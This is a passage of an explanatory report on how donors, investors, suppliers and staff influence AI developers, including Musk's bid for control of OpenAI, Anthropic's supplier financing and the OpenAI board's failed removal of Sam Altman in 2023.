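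Restrictions also need to be in writing. Musk claimed that he gave to OpenAI on two conditions, that it be open source and that it remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money came without conditions. The court dismissed the case because Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026)), so it remains unsettled whether the conditions existed.

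### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

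A board seat gives a donor information that no grant report would contain. A director sees the budget and plans early enough to object. But a director has only one vote and owes loyalty to the charity, even when the donor who arranged the seat would prefer something else. Karnofsky was still a director when OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019. There is no public evidence that his vote changed that decision, or that he wanted to change it.

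Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, after Open Philanthropy's three years of payments were due to end. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Neither seat gave Open Philanthropy control of OpenAI, but its $30 million probably bought more lasting influence than Musk's $38 million.

### Musk's bid for control

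In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed far more computing power. A July email included a request for $12 million of hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year, along with a suggestion that building AGI might take nearly $10 billion in hardware. By November, Brockman's notes put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at up to $150 million. Musk and the other founders had agreed that summer to set up a company that could take investment, and then argued about who would run it.

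Musk wanted to be the company's chief executive and own between 50% and 60% of it, according to messages and emails that OpenAI released. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever would hold three seats between them. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly". As other investors joined, the board would grow to 12 or 16 people. With 16, his four seats would fall from 57% of the votes to 25%.

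The same email contained a rule that all but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add any particular new director, so any two could block a candidate. Musk and one of his appointees could therefore have stopped the board growth that was supposed to end his control. The co-founders could have blocked candidates too, but a deadlock would have left Musk with four votes out of seven. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract making his control temporary (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). When asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk apparently said he might pass it to his children.

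Musk defended his terms by telling the jury that if he was supplying almost all the money for a for-profit company, "initial control would make sense" (Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*). Venture capitalists routinely ask for similar terms. Brockman and Sutskever objected because of what they thought the company might build. On September 20, 2017, they wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

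Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and wrote, "I will no longer fund OpenAI" until they committed to staying. He had already stopped donating cash. The Associated Press dates those donations from December 2015 to May 2017, and OpenAI says he withheld funding during the negotiations. Meanwhile, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and other running costs, and Musk kept paying the rent.

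In early October Musk offered new terms through Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, Brockman and Sutskever were to show their commitment to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicitation agreement, which would restrict them from recruiting colleagues elsewhere. They never accepted. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and warned in January 2018 that without big changes his involvement would "drop to near zero". He left the board the following month.

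Most of this record comes from OpenAI, which published it to defend itself. Musk gives a different account, testifying that his co-founders went back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Brockman's notes give this some support. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and the judge quoted that entry when sending the case to trial (Fortune, 2026). But Musk's demands are in his own emails, and both sides agree that he asked for control and didn't get it.

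Musk's withdrawal failed as a threat because OpenAI found other money. If his $38 million was 70% of all cash contributions in November 2017, the other donors had given only about $16 million by then. They eventually gave more than $90 million, so over $70 million must have come later. About $20 million of that was probably the rest of Open Philanthropy's grant. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew fast.

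None of these donors could offer billions, however. Musk wrote that same month, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Brockman had reported in January that there was an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argues that charitable contributions alone could never have covered its costs. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the original $1 billion, had it arrived, would have paid for more than six years at the rate of $150 million a year. But that rate kept rising, and Microsoft's first investment alone, in 2019, was $1 billion.

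Musk's departure probably made OpenAI's turn to investors more urgent, but Brockman and Sutskever already preferred a for-profit company, and Musk himself had been ready to own most of one. Altman testified that the departure affected OpenAI "up and down" and raised doubts about its funding.

Musk's position also brought him benefits unrelated to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI says that in early 2017 he asked it for a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. Four researchers spent significant time on this, and Tesla then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. No pledge or grant agreement gave Musk a right to that help, but he was paying most of OpenAI's bills.

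### Small donors acting together

World Vision and Susan G. Komen, two large US charities, each reversed a major decision within days, although neither depended on a single donor. Either reversal would be hard to predict from a score that measures how concentrated a charity's funding is.

World Vision is an evangelical aid organisation whose supporters sponsor children in poor countries. On March 24, 2014, its US branch announced that it would employ Christians in same-sex marriages. Evangelical leaders condemned the change, and donors began cancelling sponsorships. The board reversed the policy on March 26. The branch lost about 10,000 sponsorships at $35 a month each, or $4.2 million a year, which was less than half a percent of its roughly $1 billion annual income. The board was presumably more worried about further cancellations, since some churches were urging members to move their support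 elsewhere.

On January 31, 2012, news broke that Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, would stop making grants to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions as well as breast examinations. The grants had totalled about $680,000 the year before. Komen cited a new rule against funding organisations under investigation, while critics saw a concession to opponents of abortion. Planned Parenthood received about $3 million in donations within days, and on February 3 Komen apologised and made Planned Parenthood eligible for grants again.

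The reversal did not repair the damage. Komen's income from donations, sponsorship and race entry fees fell 22% in the following financial year, to about $270 million. Other causes may have contributed, but the fall was more than a hundred times the size of the disputed grants. World Vision could satisfy its most committed donors by backing down because they largely agreed with one another. Komen's supporters were divided over abortion, and it angered people on both sides.

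Small donors can block a decision, sometimes faster than a large donor could negotiate one, but only when the issue is simple, reaches the news, and is one they already have strong views about. A charity's decision to shorten the safety testing of an AI model would rarely meet those conditions. Ten thousand people giving $50 each would almost certainly not hear of it in time, though a large donor with a board seat might.

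### When the donor disappears

The Allen Institute for AI depended heavily on one donor but had no open quarrel with him. Its founder, Paul Allen, remained by far its most important funder, and in February 2018 he promised it $125 million over three years. He died that October. His estate continued to support the institute, but the institute's future now depended on executors and their successors, who had not chosen to create it.

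The $152 million project that the institute announced in 2025 only partly reduces this dependence. Over five years, the US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, some of it as equipment. That comes to about $30 million a year, which is less than Allen promised in 2018 even before adjusting for inflation, and it funds one project rather than whatever the institute thinks best. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the work, because researchers who use the project's open models need chips to run them.

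Several AI safety nonprofits lost a donor much more abruptly. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and others at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. Its staff resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Charities that had signed leases or hired researchers because they expected the grants had to find other money or cut back.

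Nonprofits could also lose grants they had already received, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover gifts it made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, said it would return its $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's new managers later sought information from the Center for AI Safety, another research nonprofit, about $6.5 million it had received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that housed several projects in the same movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million.

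Open Philanthropy invited applications from stranded grantees, which saved some projects but left the field more dependent on one funder. It was also a poor time for a second donor to take over, since Moskovitz's fortune was largely in technology shares, which had fallen sharply that year. A nonprofit with half its money from each funder had a respectable score of 0.5, even though both halves depended on the same boom.

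### Donors as monitors

Donor pressure can also do some good. Glaeser thought that weak oversight lets staff take over nonprofits, and he saw the lack of owners as a problem. Large donors can partly fill that gap because they have money at stake and can demand accounts that small donors would never read. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that when substantial donors sit on a charity's board and keep giving, they reassure outsiders that someone with inside knowledge still trusts the managers.

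Some evidence from art museums suggests that donors can influence how a nonprofit spends its money. In a 2017 study, David Yermack found that US museums under tighter donor restrictions shifted spending from administration to their programmes. A donor who distrusts managers would want this shift, although low administrative spending does not necessarily make a museum better.

Musk's email of September 20 can be read in the same way. He refused to be "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup", and 18 months later OpenAI created a company that investors could buy into. Musk had spent the weeks before the email negotiating for most of the shares in such a company, but a donor who cared only about keeping OpenAI a charity might have written the same sentence. The power to stop giving is as useful to a donor who wants to take control as to one who wants to protect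 the mission.

Open Philanthropy was a more conventional monitor, but it had conflicts of interest too. When it made the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. People who know enough about AI to supervise a developer often have friends, relatives or investments in the industry, so a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best-informed donors.

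### Endowments

An endowment is a fund that a charity invests, using the returns to pay its expenses. It largely removes donors' threat to leave, because they have already paid. But a charity that spends 5% of its endowment each year needs $2 billion to support a budget of $100 million. Covering the $150 million that Brockman thought OpenAI might need in 2018 would have required an endowment of $3 billion, more than 20 times everything OpenAI's donors ever gave.

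An endowed charity also loses the oversight of donors, because it doesn't have to persuade them to renew grants. Its managers still get paid if they become complacent or drift away from the mission. If its board is self-perpetuating, it may answer only to the attorney general.

A charity's incentives then depend on what its endowment holds. A charity with a varied portfolio of shares and bonds has no particular reason to favour any company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that the OpenAI Foundation's wealth exists largely on paper, in its stake in OpenAI's business. At the $130 billion valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost the Foundation $13 billion, nearly 100 times what donors gave OpenAI. If holding back a dangerous model would cause such a fall, the Foundation's directors would have to accept a smaller endowment to do it.

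## How do investors, suppliers and staff steer an AI company?

A donor who dislikes what a charity is doing can stop giving. An investor can also stop funding a company, but can negotiate a contract that grants votes, vetoes and the right to take money back. Suppliers and staff rarely have such rights, but they have informal control, which is greatest when the company cannot easily replace them.

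### Board seats, vetoes and preferred shares

Founders usually start with full control of the board and lose it as they raise money. The legal scholar Gad Weiss describes the usual pattern in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). The venture capital fund that leads a funding round takes a board seat, and smaller investors may send an observer, who attends meetings without a vote. After a few rounds, founders and investors often have equal numbers of directors, with one more director to break ties. Later, the investors may have a majority.

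Investors typically negotiate vetoes over major decisions, such as a new funding round. A fund might veto a round to stop inexperienced founders from accepting a poor offer, or because it wants to lead the round itself. It can also use the veto to press for other decisions, though it cannot force them. For example, it can offer to approve a round if the company releases an AI model, and a company that is short of money may agree.

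Preferred shares also protect investors if the company does badly. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for preferred shares that it can convert into 20% of a start-up. If the start-up sells for $30 million, converting would give the fund only $6 million, so it takes its $10 million back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If the start-up sells for $1 billion, the fund converts its shares and takes $200 million. Most start-ups fail, so venture funds rely on a few enormous successes, which gives them a reason to favour risky strategies.

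### Money that arrives in stages

Venture funds seldom give a start-up all the money it will need at once. They fund it for a year or two and then decide whether to continue. The finance scholar William Sahlman, whom Weiss quotes, called this practice, known as staging, "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist". The funds' bargaining power grows as the start-up's cash runs down. A start-up with 18 months of cash can look for other investors, while one with two months left may have to accept whatever its current backers offer. If those backers decline to invest again, new investors will wonder why the people who know the company best have refused.

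Investors can also set conditions in advance. If the company misses a target or a deadline, their next payment may shrink, or the money they have already paid may turn into debt. Turning it into debt is a serious penalty because lenders can demand repayment, which shareholders generally cannot do.

OpenAI accepted funding that depended on its restructuring while a charity still controlled it. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, which would reportedly turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit company and removed its profit caps within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due first and $30 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025, the second payment would have fallen to $10 billion.

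Refusing to restructure would have cost OpenAI $20 billion in new investment and left it owing $6.6 billion. The investors had no vote on the charity's board, which had to approve the change, but even directors who cared only about the mission had to consider a penalty almost 200 times as large as everything OpenAI's donors had given.

The conditions did not clearly define the new structure. SoftBank paid in full even after OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control of the business. The investors got ordinary shares without profit caps, and the charity kept its power to appoint the directors. Either the investors cared mostly about their returns, or they expected the charity's control to cost them very little.

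A deadline like this also gives bargaining power to anyone who can delay the deal. OpenAI needed to settle with two attorneys general and with Microsoft before the end of the year, and all three presumably knew what a delay would cost OpenAI.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that reach AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, and in return OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft.

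Microsoft has had influence over OpenAI without a seat on its board. It once had a board observer but gave up the position in 2024 because of antitrust concerns. Its 2019 agreement with OpenAI limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital until the 2025 deal. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned article in the *Harvard Law Review*.

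Microsoft has a reason to want OpenAI to gain customers both as a shareholder and as a supplier. It earns the same from an hour of computing whether OpenAI uses it to test a model for dangers or to serve customers, but only serving customers brings in money to pay OpenAI's $250 billion bill. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology could also weaken a decision by OpenAI's board to hold back a model, depending on how the contract treats unreleased models.

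### Suppliers that own Anthropic shares

Seven computing companies bought shares directly from Anthropic when it listed in November 2026. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and together they paid about $26.0 billion at the public price of $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). Their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. Amazon, another large supplier, did not buy shares in that sale but held notes that converted into 1.84 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) valued those shares at $152.8 billion at the listing price.

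The suppliers' contracts give them more influence than these shares do. Terms in Anthropic's October filing let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The public version blacks out the targets. Zinner reports that just before the listing, Anthropic could still draw $20 billion from Google under such conditions, and that Google's share purchase cut this to $10 billion. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as its chips were delivered and put to use, and it has now paid half of that.

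A revenue target rewards growth directly. If Anthropic withheld a model for safety reasons and missed a target as a result, it could lose access to Google's money just when its sales were weak. A target for chip deliveries depends less directly on sales, but it still encourages Anthropic to expand.

In the most unusual financing arrangement, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) in place of rent on the equipment it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.31 billion after three years at 9% and $1.47 billion at 13%.

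Anthropic must also pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum at about $276 billion, due as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Google's share is about $121 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $45 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

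About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, an average of $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Anthropic therefore has to grow or spend its savings, even if its suppliers make no demands. As Anthropic has grown, its computing and infrastructure costs have fallen relative to revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of it a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

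There is no public evidence that a supplier has used its rights to change how Anthropic develops or releases models, and Zinner warns against assuming that one has. If Google or Amazon withheld computing power, it would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment, since Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing and Amazon owned 14.6%. A supplier has more leverage when Anthropic asks for additional capacity than when Anthropic uses capacity it has already contracted for.

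### Staff who own shares

Staff can steer a company by threatening to leave, and owning shares affects what they want from it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on a process that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called amoral drift. A bidder may offer a high price for a company because it plans to pollute more. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one person's shares will hardly affect the outcome. Managers anticipate this and pollute more themselves, to raise profits and keep bidders away.

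OpenAI's structure protected it well against that danger. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which refused. But the article argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders while creating a stronger group with the same financial interest. It calls the members of this group "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who own shares or rights to future profits, and whose contributions the company cannot do without.

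An employee who earns only a salary has reason to prefer caution, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails, while the owners get most of the gain if it succeeds. Shares let the employee benefit too. AI researchers also have little to fear from failure because other companies are eager to hire them. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion in 2023 to $80 billion in February 2024, when staff could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital. Without dilution from new shares, $1 million of stock would have become almost $2.8 million.

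In the article's main example, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 over Altman's dismissal, which had put their planned share sale at risk. The article acknowledges that any estimate of how much the sale mattered to them is speculative. Staff may also revolt out of loyalty, or because they think their board has made a mistake.

Staff who own shares do not always favour revenue. In 2018 thousands of Google employees, many of them paid partly in shares, protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so the protest cost the employees almost nothing. By contrast, delaying an AI developer's main product for six months could cost each employee a large part of their savings.

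A stock-market listing may weaken this incentive for some people. Fortune (2026) predicted that Anthropic's listing would make hundreds of its employees millionaires. Someone who has sold $5 million of shares has less to fear from a delay than someone whose wealth is all in unsold shares. Anthropic has also created Class E shares for staff. These carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits, and employees lose them if they join a rival.

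Developers could instead tie staff shares to safety. One proposal in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* would give employees more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety, and a board under pressure could set easy goals. Harm might also take longer than three years to appear. Another proposal would pay staff in cash raised from bonds that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission. The bonds would pay low interest, and the article doubts that enough investors would buy them.

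### Formal control without leverage

Weiss argues that mission guardians may give way to investors even if they care only about society. He imagines a start-up whose product has some net value to society, positive or negative, compared with 0 if the start-up closes. A safety feature would add 10 to the product's value but make it less profitable. The start-up is nearly out of money, and its only investor threatens to let it close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

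| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian's free choice | Choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian has full legal control and good intentions, but the investor still gets the outcome it wants. A guardian who refused every avoidable risk could resist the investor, but would then deprive society of a product that does more good than harm.

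The result depends on having only one possible funder. Suppose instead that a guardian who refuses has probability p of finding another investor. In the last row, refusing is then worth 15p on average and giving in is worth 5, so the guardian should refuse if p is more than one-third. For a product worth 40 without the feature and 50 with it, p must be more than 80%. The more good guardians think a product will do, the surer they need to be of finding another funder before refusing. Many leaders of AI developers believe their products will do enormous good, which makes them easier to threaten.

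An investor's influence also depends on whether it would carry out its threat. A venture fund with 50 small investments can afford to let one fail. Microsoft would have found it much harder to write off $135 billion of OpenAI shares. But a large technology company may still get part of what it wants from a failing developer. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly made deals to hire people from the AI start-ups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection and license their technology, without buying the companies.

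### Formal control without knowledge

Weiss also doubts that outsiders would always make better decisions than profit-seeking founders. Judging the risk of an AI product takes technical skill to predict what the system might do and policy skill to understand what that would mean for society. Anyone could see how bad a failure would be in an AI system that chose targets for nuclear missiles, but only technical experts could judge how likely a failure was. A program that recommends music is simpler, but engineers might not see how it affects a country's culture.

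Founders usually know the technology better than outside directors, who are not involved in daily work. A director who suspects the founders' motives may therefore block a product that the founders have correctly described as safe. The problem mainly arises when founders say a product is safe, because a director has little reason to doubt founders who warn that their own product is dangerous, since the warning costs them money.

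This is a good argument for giving guardians their own technical staff and outside testers, but a weaker one for leaving control with investors, who have the same difficulty. Weiss says founders' advantage is greatest before there is a product, when outsiders have nothing to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic passed that stage years ago. He does not judge how well either company's structure has worked, because two companies are too few to generalise from.

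### Profit caps and strategic investors

A profit cap is meant to make investors care less about maximizing profit. According to Weiss, it does little to restrain strategic investors, which invest partly to gain customers, technology or staff. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units, only 11% put financial returns ahead of such goals. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, although other investors supplied part of that money.

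OpenAI's cap limited what Microsoft could earn as a shareholder, but not what it could charge for computing or earn by putting OpenAI's models in its own products. Executives can also profit from deals that the cap does not cover, even when the terms are fair. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had a financial interest, including the fusion company Helion.

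A cap can also make investors oppose spending on safety. Suppose an investor's stake is worth $100 million, exactly its cap. A safety programme is equally likely to cut the stake to $80 million, because of its cost, or raise it to $160 million, because customers trust the product. Without a cap, the stake would be worth $120 million on average, so the investor would support the programme. With the cap, the investor gets only $100 million in the good outcome, so the average is $90 million and the investor objects.

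The cap matters only when an investor is near it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that Microsoft's cap would have been $1.3 trillion, 100 times its $13 billion investment. Microsoft's stake in October 2025 was worth about a tenth of that. But the 2024 funding round required OpenAI to remove the caps, so at least some investors cared about them. Weiss's argument is convincing for Microsoft and weaker for SoftBank or Thrive Capital, which sell OpenAI no computing power and depend far more on the value of their shares.

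### When a developer can refuse

Start-ups get better terms when money is plentiful. Weiss cites a study by Spencer Williams, which found that the supply of venture capital affects both the price investors pay and the other terms they get. In October 2024, OpenAI was popular enough to ask its investors not to fund five rival start-ups. It still agreed to restructure, so even a developer with many willing funders may accept a condition they all want, such as removing profit caps.

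Anthropic was in a stronger position two years later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive. Investors then bought its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, although they would have no say over most of the board. The most successful developers can evidently attract capital despite unusual governance, which Weiss had warned might drive it away, but a small start-up with the same structure might struggle.

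Computing power is harder to replace than money, because moving a model to a different company's chips takes time and engineering work. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by buying from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, one of the firm's analysts says this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has. The four named suppliers also build their own AI models, so Anthropic depends on its competitors.

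Anthropic's independence could also shrink quickly. It has committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If its sales stopped growing, it would still owe much of that money and new funders would be scarce, so investors and suppliers could then demand the most from it.

### Investors who ask for more safety

Investors can have financial reasons to want a safer product, since accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A few also care about AI risk for its own sake. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. But there are few public examples of large investors making their money conditional on safety, while conditions about revenue, chip deliveries and corporate structure are well documented.

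Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft wanted to move faster and tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, as it confirmed in 2024.

Shareholders of listed companies have pressed for caution more openly, but usually by asking for information. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote. At Amazon in 2019, a proposal for an independent study of the civil-rights risks of its facial-recognition software won about 27%, and a proposal to stop selling the software to governments won about 2%.

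## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night, although no court, regulator or shareholder had overruled it, the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were giving up their seats.

Much of the detail about those days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Many of the witnesses had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted to remove Altman, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

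### Four votes out of six

The charity's board chose its own members, so investors had no vote on who sat on it or who ran the company. The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left over the following months, and the board did not replace them. Three of the remaining six directors were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was chair and president; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of the outsiders held shares in OpenAI.

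The departures made a dismissal possible. Sutskever had considered one for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, but was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A dismissal needed five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six. Altman's opponents had exactly four, so if one had backed out, the board would have split three to three.

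They also had reason to hurry. In October Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Even if Toner stayed, two new directors loyal to Altman could have produced a tied vote.

### What the directors knew

Sutskever supplied most of the written evidence. He compiled a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, because he thought if Altman heard of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He used disappearing email because he worried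 about leaks.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo. Sutskever believed what Murati told him and did not check it. For example, he wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job running the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

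In the most serious allegation, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether their colleague Jason Kwon thought the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the joint safety board with Microsoft. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Under questioning in 2025, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain other employees, but he did not recall the directors discussing this.

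The outside directors had their own complaints. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that this was only a "research preview" of existing technology, according to court filings reported by GeekWire. McCauley testified that Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner said there was "no one single cause", Fortune (2026) reported.

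Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But several people who worked closely with Altman described the same habit independently of the memo. Murati had sent him written criticism of his management in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. She testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The directors probably had good reason to distrust Altman, but they had done little to convince anyone else.

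### From Thursday to Tuesday

The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night. On Friday she telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon Pacific time. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no other warning.

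The directors announced the decision at once. They wrote that "a deliberative review process" had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example of his lack of candor. The announcement also said that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

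On Saturday Microsoft prepared to take in OpenAI's staff. Its president, Brad Smith, had lawyers draw up papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team, including matching their pay and unvested shares, would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees.

The directors also looked for outside help. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were much more favourable. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft might also have blocked a merger, because its 2019 investment gave it approval rights over mergers.

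By Sunday evening the directors needed another chief executive. According to Toner, Murati had told them that she would serve only if they could "legitimize" the decision. Murati was now working for Altman's return. The board said it stood by the dismissal and appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and members of his team.

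OpenAI's staff replied on Monday with an open letter calling on the directors to resign. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" themselves and join Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), but nobody has produced evidence of a much lower number.

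Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. His switching sides damaged the board's credibility but not its legal power. With Altman and Brockman off the board, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining seats.

The three negotiated on Tuesday over who would replace them, while Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft by text. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to Greene and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the next March. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports these names from an unredacted exhibit. Nadella testified that Altman started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him.

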